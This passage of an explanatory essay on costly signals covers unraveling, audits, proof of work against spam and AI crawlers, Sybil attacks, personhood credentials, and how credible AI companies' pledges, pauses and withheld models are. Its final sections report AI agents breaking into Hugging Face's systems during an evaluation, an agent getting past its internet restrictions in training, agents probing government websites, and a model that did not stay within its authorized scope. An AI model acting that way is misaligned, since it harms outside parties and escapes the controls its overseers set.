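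This pattern breaks down at the top of the scale, because sellers can't claim more than a 10. If qualities are evenly spread, everyone above about 6.8 claims a 10, and buyers can't tell these sellers apart. Kartik's own 2009 model of lying costs also has inflated claims and pooling at the top of the scale.

### Why silence looks bad

A stag cannot roar without revealing something about his size, but a seller with an unfavorable inspection report can keep it in a drawer. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why this may not help. Their argument applies to claims that a sender can prove but cannot falsify. (An attestation, a signed statement of which software a machine is running, is meant to provide such proof.)

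Suppose equal numbers of used generators are worth $12,000, $6,000 and $3,000. Every owner has an engineer's report that states the generator's true value, and can show it for free.

1. If nobody shows a report, buyers pay the average, $7,000. Owners of the best generators therefore show theirs and get $12,000.
2. Buyers now know that a generator without a report is worth $6,000 or $3,000, and pay $4,500. Owners of the middle ones then show their reports too.
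3. Only the worst generators are left, so buyers pay $3,000 for any generator without a report.

Economists call this process unraveling. It works without fines or wasteful spending because the owner of a bad generator cannot make a false claim and gains nothing by keeping quiet. But it depends on buyers knowing that every owner has a report and could show it for free.

| Reports | Who shows one | Price without a report |
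|---|---|---|
| Free, and every owner has one | Best and middle | $3,000 |
| Showing one costs $4,000 | Best only | $4,500 |
| Free, but only 90% of owners have one | Best and middle, if they have one | $4,000 |
| Free, but only 40% of owners have one | Best, if they have one | $6,231 |

If a report costs $4,000, the owner of a middle generator would net only $2,000 by proving its value, so unraveling stops after the first step. If it costs $2,000, the result depends on which of two expectations buyers hold, and either one turns out to be correct. If buyers pay $4,500 for a generator without a report, owners of middle ones stay silent, since proof would net them only $4,000. If buyers assume the worst and pay $3,000, these owners buy the report.

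When some owners have no report, an owner with a bad one can claim that the generator was never inspected, which is cheap talk. If 90 percent of owners have reports, an owner of one of the worst generators gains $1,000 by hiding the report. If only 40 percent do, owners of middle generators also gain by hiding theirs. Requiring every owner to get an inspection would restart the unraveling, even if showing the result remained voluntary.

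### Paying for proof or relying on a good name

In Kido and Ohtsubo's model of the trading-card market, a seller with $70 of future business at stake could give fully credible descriptions of cards worth up to $100. If a card would be worth $120 in good condition, buyers allow for bluffing by paying $106 for a described card and $36 for an undescribed one. The $70 gap equals the bluffer's expected loss, so bluffing is no better than silence. Grading costs $21, which would leave the seller of a good card with $99, so describing it is still the better choice. For a card worth $150, a description brings $115 and grading nets $129, so the seller has it graded.

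Between $100 and $130, this seller's descriptions are only partly credible but still earn more than grading would. A better reputation raises both limits by the same amount. The eBay listings do not show which descriptions were false, so they cannot confirm that this middle range exists.

Kido and Ohtsubo also assume that an undescribed card always sells for the average value of all cards. By the logic of unraveling, buyers should value such a card less once owners of good cards describe or grade theirs. If buyers assumed every undescribed card was bad, the seller in the example would switch to grading at $91 instead of $130. But many sellers who make no claim may not know how a grader would rate their card, in which case buyers could infer little from their silence.

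### Checking some of the claims

Inspecting every claim is often too expensive, but a receiver can inspect some of them and punish the lies it finds. Suppose an employee can gain $200 from a false expense claim. If the employer checks it, the employee gets nothing and loses a bonus of $1,800. With *G* for the gain, *F* for the penalty and *p* for the share of claims checked, lying doesn't pay when

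*p* > *G*/(*G* + *F*)

Here the employer has to check more than 10 percent of claims. That threshold rises to 25 percent with a penalty of $600, and with no penalty the employer would have to check every claim.

A larger penalty saves money by allowing fewer checks, but it can't exceed what the employee has to lose. Honest employees can also lose money through mistakes. If one check in 50 wrongly condemns an honest claim, and 10 percent of claims are checked, an honest employee loses an average of $4 per claim. Raising the penalty and checking just enough to deter lying keeps the average at $4, but fewer honest employees are penalized and each loses more.

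The employer also needs a reason to keep checking. A check that costs $10 and saves $200 when it exposes a lie is worthwhile only if more than 5 percent of claims are false. If everyone is honest, the employer saves money by not checking, but then lying becomes profitable again. The result is a hybrid equilibrium in which 5 percent of claims are false and the employer checks 10 percent. As in the Sidney game, the proportions respond oddly to costs. Doubling the penalty roughly halves the number of checks but leaves the share of false claims at 5 percent. An employer who wants to eliminate lying has to commit in advance to checking, for example by choosing one in eight claims at random even if no one has lied recently. Language-model agents with a limited budget for checking face the same choice.

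### Punishing false badges

Some animals check each other's claims by fighting. The paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* has dark facial markings, and wasps whose markings are more broken up tend to be better fighters. Chisausky and colleagues say the markings probably cost very little to produce, so a weak wasp could presumably develop the markings of a strong one. In 2004, Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale altered the facial markings of some wasps and staged contests between pairs of strangers. Winners were considerably more aggressive toward losers with altered faces than toward losers in a control group.

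Dominant Harris's sparrows have more black on the head and throat. In 1978, Sievert and Frank Rohwer dyed some low-ranking birds black, gave others testosterone, which makes birds more aggressive, and did both to a third group. Only the birds that received both treatments rose in rank, which suggests that rivals respond to behavior as well as appearance. The black plumage therefore stays an honest signal only if aggression is too costly for weak birds but not for strong ones.

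A wasp or sparrow that tests a rival risks injury. If all badges were honest, an animal that never tested them would avoid this risk and lose nothing. False badges could then spread until testing became worthwhile again. *Cost, expenditure and vulnerability* (2017) models signals whose cost depends partly on how the receiver behaves, and finds that they can lead to partly informative communication instead of complete honesty.

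Ignoring a liar is safer than attacking one. Marsili reports that several species, including ground squirrels and vervet monkeys, ignore or shun individuals that often give unreliable signals. People also gossip, so a liar can lose the trust of people who never heard the lie. Speakers can choose how much of their reputation to risk. Marsili notes that a confident claim persuades more than one hedged with "maybe", but does more damage to the speaker's reputation if it proves false.

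## Computational proof of work against spam and fake identities

People can shun a liar only if they recognize him when he comes back, and on the internet a sender whom everyone ignores can open a new account within minutes. Email costs almost nothing to send, so a seller of fake pills can write to millions of strangers and profit from a few dozen orders. Recipients who can't judge a stranger by reputation can still refuse any message that doesn't come with evidence of some effort.

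Proof of work is the solution to a puzzle that takes a computer a lot of work to find and very little to check, so it is evidence that the work was done. Dwork and Naor (1993) proposed it in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, after one of them returned from a short vacation to 241 messages. They wanted to deter junk mail without making a note to a friend cost as much as a postage stamp, so their scheme required computing time from senders instead of money.

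One of their puzzles is to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime. For example, the square of 7 is 49, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. Anyone given the 7 can check it with one multiplication, but finding it from 3 and 23 takes more work. With a prime of about 300 digits in place of 23, checking still takes one multiplication, while finding the number takes about a thousand.

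Dwork and Naor also require that solving a thousand puzzles take about a thousand times as long as solving one. Each puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so a company that writes to a thousand people must solve a thousand puzzles.

Some bulk mail is welcome, such as a conference's letters to its applicants. In the original scheme, a central authority has a secret shortcut that makes the puzzles easy, and it charges approved senders to use the shortcut. Recipients can also list friends and mailing lists whose messages they accept without a puzzle.

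### How Hashcash works

*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a system that Back had proposed in 1997 without knowing of the earlier work. The system has no secret shortcut, so nobody has to trust an authority to guard one. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of bits. Changing one character of the text changes the string unpredictably.

1. The sender's computer writes down the recipient's address, the date and a random starting value, and adds a number.
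2. It computes the hash of this text.
3. If the hash begins with *k* zero bits, the text is a valid token. If not, the computer tries another number.
4. The recipient's computer hashes the token once and counts the zeros.

The best known way to find a token is trial and error. Each bit of the hash has an even chance of being zero, so finding a hash with the required k zeros takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, as *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) explains. That is about a million attempts for 20 zeros, and each additional zero doubles the number. A computer that makes two million attempts a second needs about half a second on average for 20 zeros and half a minute for 26. Search times vary by chance, and one search in twenty takes more than three times the average.

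The address in each token prevents a spammer from using one token for many people, because each recipient's computer rejects tokens addressed to anyone else. It also keeps a list of the tokens it has received and rejects repeats. Tokens carry a date, so the computer can delete them from the list once they expire.

The date doesn't stop an attacker from working ahead. Back imagines one who spends a year making tokens for a single day and then floods a server with them. He suggests adding something nobody can know in advance, such as the week's winning lottery numbers.

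### The same puzzle for everyone

A token shows only that some computer did the work. An honest sender and a spammer with the same computer need the same time to make one, so the puzzle resembles the trade association's gold seal for lathes. If it costs both of them *C*, it can separate them only when

B(true) > *C* > B(false)

where B is what it is worth to the sender to have one message delivered. For email this looks promising. A spammer earns a tiny fraction of a cent per message and has to send tens of thousands a day, whereas most people send a few dozen that matter much more to them. A cost too small for honest senders to notice might put the spammer out of business.

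Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day, including its purchase price, electricity and internet connection. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, the spammer had to send 20,000 emails a day to break even. The computer could not send that many if each email required a puzzle that took more than 4.3 seconds to solve.

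The rate spammers charge could rise to 0.1 cents per email, which they once charged and some advertisers could still afford. If 0.003 percent of recipients respond and each mortgage inquiry is worth $50, an email is worth 0.15 cents to the lender. At 0.1 cents, a spammer could cover the costs and earn a living by sending only 2,000 emails a day from each computer. To limit each computer to that number, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

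Spammers could also get computing for free by using viruses to take over other people's computers, which could solve puzzles without their owners noticing. Laurie and Clayton assumed a pool of a million such machines. To reduce spam to 1 percent of legitimate email, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds, which would limit each machine to 250 messages a day. An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would spend almost six hours a day solving puzzles for its owner's mail.

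Many people send far more email than average. Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with one day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

| Aim | Emails per machine per day | Time per puzzle | Customers over the daily limit | Customers over the hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make spam unprofitable | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 0.62% | 5% |
| Cut spam to 1% of legitimate email | 250 | 346 seconds | 1.56% | 13% |

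The daily figure in the first row allows for honest senders whose computers are four times slower than the spammer's. The hourly figures are higher because many people switch on their computers shortly before sending mail. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email would not work.

The first row is less damaging than it looks, because the limit restricts honest senders only if they rely on the computer they already have. At a dollar per machine per day, a business could get another 1,000 puzzles solved for 50 cents.

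Hijacked computers are a more serious problem because the spammer pays nothing for the work while honest senders pay in full, the opposite of the cost difference a credible signal needs. Only the number of hijacked machines limits how much the spammer can send, and a harder puzzle slows honest senders by the same factor as the spammer.

The calculation also assumes that senders solve a puzzle for every message. Hashcash's inventor objected that only messages to strangers need one. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that he and Clayton had wanted to assess proof of work on its own, and that such exemptions would bring many complications. With the exemptions, someone who sends 5 of their 60 daily emails to strangers would need less than half an hour of computing a day, even with the 346-second puzzle. But a spammer who has taken over that person's computer could also email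 their friends without solving a puzzle.

### Charging by reputation

In *Proof of Work can Work*, Liu and Camp (2006) proposed making the puzzle harder for senders with a bad record. In the simpler of their two models, a sender with a new address has to spend 350 seconds on the puzzle for each email. After 14 emails without a complaint, the time falls to 10 seconds. If a filter flags an email as spam, the time goes back up to 350 seconds for the next 14.

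The simulation used a filter that catches 99 percent of spam and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest email. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message, and honest senders spent about 52. Using a sender's record makes the same signal easier for honest senders to produce, as ability makes education easier in Spence's model. Plain Hashcash requires the same work from every sender.

But with a filter that good, the puzzle would add little. Laurie and Clayton estimate that each person gets an average of about 80 spam emails a day, and the filter alone would let through fewer than one of them. The proposal looks more useful with a poor filter. If the filter caught only one spam email in five, spammers would still need about 335 seconds per message under the same rules, because they would seldom get 14 in a row past it.

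Wrongly flagged messages do more damage. If the rate of wrongly flagged messages were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, honest senders would need about three minutes of computing for each email. An honest newcomer would need 82 minutes of computing for the first 14 messages. This requirement for newcomers can't be much lower, or spammers would switch to a new address as soon as the old one had a bad record.

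### Anubis and the AI crawlers

Hashcash never caught on for email, but the idea returned in 2025 as a defense against AI companies' crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages in bulk. According to Slashdot, Amazon's crawlers had repeatedly brought down a code server run by the developer Xe Iaso. Filtering them out didn't work because they were disguised as ordinary browsers and sent their requests through home internet connections.

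Iaso then wrote Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle like Hashcash's before it can open a site. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* explains that the browser stores the result as a signed token and sends it with every later request, so people don't have to wait at every page. Techaro's project description, *Anubis*, calls the program "a bit of a nuclear response" and warns that it will probably keep a site out of some search engines.

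In August 2025, Ormandy, in *Anubis*, calculated what the puzzles cost a crawler. With the default settings, a solution needs 16 zero bits, or 2¹⁶ attempts on average, and is good for a week. A small server that Google provides free of charge can make about 2²¹ attempts a second, enough for 32 puzzles. Ormandy used the project's 11,508 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of sites using Anubis:

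11,508 × 2¹⁶ / 2²¹ ≈ 360 seconds

Six minutes of computing on a free server would thus buy a week's access to all of them. Ormandy argues that the puzzle mainly burdens the wrong people, because AI companies have data centers full of processors, while visitors with slow devices complain about the wait.

One reply is that a crawler needs far more than one token per site. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage points out that crawlers often send each request from a new address, and that Anubis makes each new address solve a puzzle. A crawler that reuses one token avoids the repeated puzzles, but the site can then recognize it and slow it down.

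At 32 puzzles a second, a crawler that solves one puzzle for each of half a million pages would need 15,625 seconds, or about 4.3 hours, on the same free server. Another commenter in the discussion estimates that a processor core costs about one cent an hour, so the whole job would cost less than five cents. The puzzles would deter the crawler's operator only if a page were worth less to them than a hundred-thousandth of a cent.

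Sites could set harder puzzles, but visitors won't wait more than a few seconds. Even if every puzzle kept a core busy for two seconds, solving half a million would cost only about $2.80.

Running a full browser may take a crawler more computing power than solving the puzzle. According to a 404 Media article quoted in Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*, crawlers could in theory imitate people using browsers, but they would need more computing power to do so. This is a better argument for requiring a browser than for making it solve puzzles. Any test that only a working browser can pass would have the same effect on crawlers, without slowing down people with old phones.

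Anubis did stop many crawlers at first. Slashdot quotes a March 2025 report that only about 3.2 percent of requests to a code server run by GNOME, a free software project, got past it. Since solving the puzzle takes almost no computation, the crawlers behind most of the blocked requests probably never tried. Several commenters in the copy on frontpage agree that Anubis mainly stops crude crawlers.

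If so, the deterrent is the one-time job of programming a crawler to solve the puzzles. That job isn't worth doing for one small site, but it may be for ten thousand, so the protection weakens as more sites adopt it. In *ai bot traffic*, Corbet gives this as a reason for not installing such a system at LWN, the Linux news site he edits.

Codeberg, a code-hosting community in Berlin, reported in August 2025 that crawlers could now solve Anubis's puzzles. According to Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*, the crawlers slowed the site so badly that the effect resembled a deliberate attack, and some came from networks operated by Huawei. Andy (2025) mentions in *Anubis for Debian Server?* that SourceHut, another code host, had tried Anubis but switched to a tool that doesn't use such puzzles.

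Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, reported "quite some success" with Anubis that November, so some crawlers evidently still hadn't learned to solve its puzzles. He too expected crawlers to solve them once enough sites used them.

### Counting processors

A crawler that uses thousands of addresses to get around a limit carries out a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to gain influence or evade limits. Douceur studied such attacks in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), focusing on networks whose members know each other only through messages. These networks often store a file on several computers in case one has a dishonest owner, but this doesn't help if the same owner controls them all.

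Two accounts can prove that they are separate only by doing something together that one computer could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved that such tests have severe limits:

- An attacker can claim as many identities as its computer is times faster than the slowest one that must be able to join. If an old phone needs ten seconds for the puzzle, a server 500 times as fast can pass for 500 members.
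- The network has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and add an identity each time.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, a few false identities are enough to admit any number of others. In a network where three members have to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker needs only three.
- Members who vouch for others must also coordinate their tests. If 300 honest members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with one slow computer can show a different identity to each group of three and end up with 100.

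Douceur concluded that large networks cannot realistically meet these conditions, and so need a central authority to certify identities. Anubis cannot meet them either, because visitors arrive at different times and a crawler can collect tokens one by one. Network addresses help somewhat, since an organization assigns them, but a crawler that sends its requests through thousands of home connections looks like thousands of households.

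Proof of work measures computing power, so it cannot show how many people or agents are behind it. An AI agent with a thousand machines can pass for a thousand agents, and agents that share one slow machine can solve no more puzzles together than one of them could alone.

### Bitcoin and proof of stake

The digital currency Bitcoin gets around this by tying influence to computing power. Participants called miners compete to add the next block of payments to a shared record. Blockstream's *Hashcash* explains that a block is valid only if the miner has found a value that produces a suitable hash. A miner with 10 percent of the network's computing power therefore adds about 10 percent of the blocks. If the miner split that power among 1,000 false names, each name would add about 0.01 percent of the blocks, and the total would still be about 10 percent.

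Miners earn coins for a block only if the rest of the network accepts it. Suppose a block takes $90,000 worth of electricity and earns $100,000. An honest miner makes a $10,000 profit. A miner who includes a forged payment spends the same $90,000 and earns nothing, because other participants can easily check the payments and will reject the block. This protection can fail if one party has more than half of all the computing power, since it can then outpace everyone else and replace recent blocks to take back its own payments.

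Electricity is a sunk cost, even for honest miners. Proof of stake uses a deposit instead. Participants lock up some of their coins, and the system randomly picks who adds the next block, with each participant's chances proportional to the coins they locked up. Anyone who signs two conflicting blocks loses part of the deposit, and the two signatures are the evidence. Ethereum, another large digital currency, switched from proof of work to proof of stake in 2022.

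False names don't help here either, since splitting a deposit among them doesn't make it larger. Honest participants can eventually withdraw their coins, so the system consumes far fewer resources than mining does. But influence now depends on wealth, and newcomers have to buy coins before they can take part.

Deposits could work for email as well, and Liu and Camp mention bonds as one way to charge senders. Suppose every email to a stranger came with a 50-cent deposit that the recipient could destroy. If recipients destroyed the deposits on 80 percent of spam and 1 percent of honest email, a message would cost a spammer 40 cents on average and an honest sender half a cent. But no signature can prove that an email is spam. Recipients who gain nothing by destroying a deposit may not bother, and if they could keep the money, they would have a reason to call every message spam.

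### One credential per person

An online poll needs to count people, and neither processors nor coins can do that. A personhood credential is a digital credential that an issuer gives each person only once. It lets the holder prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which one. A typical design has three steps:

1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person who has not enrolled before, for example by examining a passport or scanning an iris.
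2. The issuer signs a secret number that stays on the person's phone.
3. For each website, the phone uses the secret to compute a different pseudonym, and proves that a valid credential lies behind it without revealing the secret.

A person always has the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site can limit each person to one account and keep out people it has banned. Two sites cannot match a person's pseudonyms by comparing their records. The issuer is the kind of central authority that Douceur thought necessary.

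A second identity on the site would then require another person's cooperation, which usually costs more than a fraction of a second of computing. But people can sell or lend their credentials. A price of $20 would deter a spammer who makes $3 from each account, but not a fraudster who collects a $50 sign-up bonus. Holders can also let an AI agent use their account, so the credential limits the number of accounts without showing who writes the messages.

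The scheme can also threaten privacy. The issuer knows who has enrolled, and if thieves steal its iris scans, the victims cannot change their irises. An issuer that secretly kept a copy of each person's secret could work out their pseudonyms and track them across sites. A government could refuse credentials to its critics, shutting them out of every website that requires one.

Other people would be excluded unintentionally, such as refugees without passports and people whose eyes the scanner cannot read. Accepting credentials from several issuers would let more of them in and make it harder for any one issuer to shut people out. But someone who enrolled with three issuers could open three accounts unless the issuers compared their records, and comparing records would put privacy at greater risk.

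## Costly signals from AI developers and governments

A personhood credential shows that an account belongs to a real person, but not what that person will do next. When governments and companies make threats or promises, the hidden fact is whether they will follow through. A country that threatens war over a province may back down when challenged, and a company that promises to stop training a dangerous AI model may keep training it.

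In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make such statements credible. Leaders sink costs when they do something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops. They tie their hands when they make backing down costly, usually by speaking in public so that voters will punish a retreat. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely than sinking costs does. Fearon noted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real crisis, but did not settle why.

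### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two signals differ in two ways. The sender incurs a sunk cost immediately and regardless of what happens later, but with tied hands it incurs a cost later and only if it breaks its word. Treating these differences separately yields two more kinds of signal, installment costs and reducible costs. The AI examples in the table come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

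| | The sender pays in any case | The cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Payment now | Sunk cost: building facilities for testing AI models | Reducible cost: investing in AI models that people can interpret |
| Payment later | Installment cost: keeping account of the chips in data centers | Tied hands: a public commitment to test models |

Many signals combine several of these costs. When the United States keeps nuclear weapons in an allied country, it pays once to equip the base and then every year to guard and maintain it. Quek estimates the yearly cost at about $260 million per base. The annual payments convince others only if they expect the payments to continue, so they may be less convincing than the same amount already spent.

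A reducible cost is one that the sender partly recovers by keeping its word. Bomb shelters are a waste of money if there is no war, but they make a war less terrible for the country that built them, which makes its threat to fight more believable. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Shortly before the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a settlement, he learned that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties.

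*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies costly signaling to promises of peace. A government could put assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its promise.

### How credible people find them

Quek tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each person read about only one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 out of 10, and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

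| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the signals, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than a cost of 0. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal suggests the sender wouldn't pay for a stronger one. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible at both 2 and 10. Quek concludes that all four signals can work when the cost is high, but the evidence for installment costs is weak. An installment cost of 10 was more convincing than a cost of 2, but not significantly more convincing than no cost.

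Credibility ratings for the threats that cost nothing ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, although they should all have been equal, since it doesn't matter when a cost is paid if the cost is zero. The wording alone may therefore have shifted ratings by more than a point. Credibility rose most steeply with cost for reducible costs, partly because the zero-cost version was rated so low. At a cost of 10, reducible costs were about as credible as tied hands.

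The experiment also measured what people thought of a threat, not how they would respond to one. In an earlier experiment by Quek, receivers were equally likely to back down with or without a sunk-cost signal.

### When everyone promises peace

A threat that only determined countries gain from making is easier to believe than a promise of peace, because almost any country would like its rivals to think it is peaceful.

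*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models a meeting between members of two groups, each of whom decides whether to attack. Groups are either normal or bad, and bad groups always attack. Suppose a normal group gets 1 from mutual peace, 0.5 from attacking a peaceful opponent, 0 from mutual attack, and −1 from staying peaceful while being attacked. A normal group should then stay peaceful only if the other side is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

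Before the two sides decide whether to fight, one can say that it comes in peace. A normal side wants to be believed so that both can avoid a fight, but a bad side wants the same so that it can attack an opponent who isn't fighting. The other side therefore learns nothing from the claim, just as Sally's claim to high ability was no evidence of it because she wanted the better-paid job in any case.

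Gyarmathy and Lukyanov claim that an arbitrarily small difference in cost restores some information, as long as the peaceful message costs bad groups the most. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it has receivers staying peaceful toward senders who are about to attack. The claim can still hold when the receiver is already inclined to trust the sender. If four in five groups are normal, a normal receiver would stay peaceful without any message. The message then hardly affects the response, so a tiny cost can be enough to keep bad groups from sending it.

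The message must carry more than a tiny cost when the receiver is distrustful. If only half of all groups are normal, the receiver attacks unless the message changes its mind. A normal sender will risk peace only if the receiver is at least two-thirds likely to stay peaceful. That chance of peace is worth at least 0.33 to a bad sender, or two-thirds of the 0.5 it gains from being believed, so the message must cost a bad sender at least that much. A flat cost of 0.6 would separate the two types, because a normal sender gains 1 from being believed and a bad sender gains only 0.5.

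### When the aggressor has more to gain

Patell and Guest think that powerful AI could reverse this last inequality. They consider a scenario in which the United States has far better AI than anyone else, which gives it a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way against any rival indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is certain or even possible. But a rival might fear it enough to start a war to prevent it, so the United States would want to promise in advance not to abuse its advantage.

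Suppose that avoiding this war is worth 100 to any American government, and that an aggressive government would gain another 200 by dominating its rivals later. Being believed is then worth 100 to a restrained government and 300 to an aggressive one, so an aggressive government would accept any sunk or installment cost that a restrained one would.

A penalty of more than 200 for breaking the promise would work better. An aggressive government would then have no reason to break it, and a restrained one would never incur the penalty. Such a penalty gives both kinds of government a reason to keep the promise, but it does not show which kind made it.

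A penalty for breaking a promise works only if somebody imposes it. A country with overwhelming power could ignore foreign protests, and its own voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest therefore prefer reducible costs such as escrow, which don't depend on anyone's disapproval, though the assets would have to be worth more to the country than domination. A sum that is huge today may also seem trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer.

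A costly signal sent today cannot guarantee that a government will keep its promise later. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may find unlimited power more tempting than expected.

These difficulties are greatest if rivals are sure that the United States will gain the advantage and would abuse it. Patell and Guest argue that a rival that doubts either may need only a little reassurance to decide that a preventive war isn't worth the risk. If the rival also expects to catch up, the promise has to last only until it does.

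### CSET's three cases

CSET's October 2023 report *Decoding Intentions* was the first to fully apply the four kinds of cost to AI. It argues that private companies lead much of AI development and may have different aims from their governments, so rival states could easily misread their actions. Costly signals could help where trust is low. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that such signals work differently today than in the Cold War, and recommends that governments practice sending and reading them in crisis exercises.

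The report's definition of a costly signal is narrower than its list of examples. A signal counts as costly under this definition if the sender loses something by backing down. That describes tied hands but not sunk or installment costs, which the sender bears even if it keeps its word.

One of the three case studies covers military AI and autonomous weapons, and another covers American support for "democratic AI", which protects privacy and civil liberties. This support could cost the United States more than it intended, because partners who don't share these values may turn away and critics may accuse it of hypocrisy.

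The third case compares two companies. OpenAI published a "system card" describing the risks of its GPT-4 model when it launched the model. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. CSET considered the delay the more convincing signal because Anthropic gave up possible revenue. (Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time.)

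The delay in releasing Claude is evidence of caution only if the model was otherwise ready to sell. A company with an unfinished product would also have waited, and outsiders could see the release date but not the reason for it.

### Pledges, pauses and withheld models

In 2026, AI companies made several moves that they presented as restraint. Such a move is better evidence of sincerity if the company gave up something valuable, an insincere company would not have done the same, outsiders can see the move, and the company cannot easily reverse it.

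In February, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had already faced criticism over a 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time its models reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company later treated Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model without publicly defining the fourth. When it announced the model, Anthropic said only that it had ruled out a need for fourth-level protection.

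A pledge binds a company only if breaking it would leave the company worse off than keeping it. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, so the pledge was never strong evidence of what it would do. On an unfriendly reading, the company kept the pledge while it cost nothing and dropped it when a pause might have become expensive.

On a friendlier reading, Anthropic risked its reputation to admit that it would not stop while rivals kept going. A company that wanted to deceive people could have kept the old wording and ignored it. The new promise covers fewer situations but is easier to believe, because a company with a large lead loses less by pausing. The change also supports the argument that only rules for every company can cause a pause, and Anthropic may have wanted lawmakers to conclude this.

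Withholding a finished model costs a developer more than making a pledge. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, on April 7 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because it was too good at hacking. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so they could strengthen their defenses first.

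Such a delay can be expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that developers have only a few months to earn back the cost of a leading model before competitors catch up. Outsiders could see that the model was not on general sale, but they couldn't tell how much revenue Anthropic had given up, since the announcement also advertised the model's abilities. A company that feared only lawsuits over hacking might have made the same decision.

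OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In late September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an agent that had got past its internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, which leaves the company to decide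 when to resume.

The pauses slowed OpenAI down in a fast-moving competition. But a company that cared only about limiting its legal liability would also stop to find out why its agents were breaking into other people's computers. Outsiders can't see whether a training run has stopped, and OpenAI can restart one whenever it likes.

The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Customers can at least verify that the model isn't on sale. OpenAI loses some sales, though perhaps not many while customers can still pay for the previous version. It also avoids the embarrassment of another incident.

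These facts fit sincere caution and damage control about equally well, and they also fit an attempt to influence regulation. Earlier in September, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, and a company that has just stopped its own training is in a better position to help write them. A pause would distinguish these motives better if it came before any accident, or if the company stated in advance what evidence would allow it to resume and let someone else judge that evidence.

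### The penalty for acting alone

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain as public relations. The company wanted assurances about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off*, the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic equivalent assurances and went ahead with OpenAI, which says it shares some of the same principles.

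A company that cared only about the contract would presumably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it cared about something besides the contract. The refusal may not have prevented anything, however, since the military obtained its AI from a competitor. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI's terms are weaker or stronger in practice, because the deployment is classified.

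If restraint regularly sends business to less cautious rivals, it will be a clear signal, but few companies will be able to afford it. Anthropic's revised pause policy addresses this problem by making a pause depend on the company's lead. Companies could also promise to pause if their rivals do, but each would need to know whether the others had stopped. A law requiring everyone to pause would prevent this loss of business to rivals, but obeying it would no longer distinguish sincere companies from the rest.

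### What outside evaluators add

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged to do the same. An insincere company can make this promise as easily as a sincere one, but keeping it is riskier for a company with something to hide, because the evaluators may find it.

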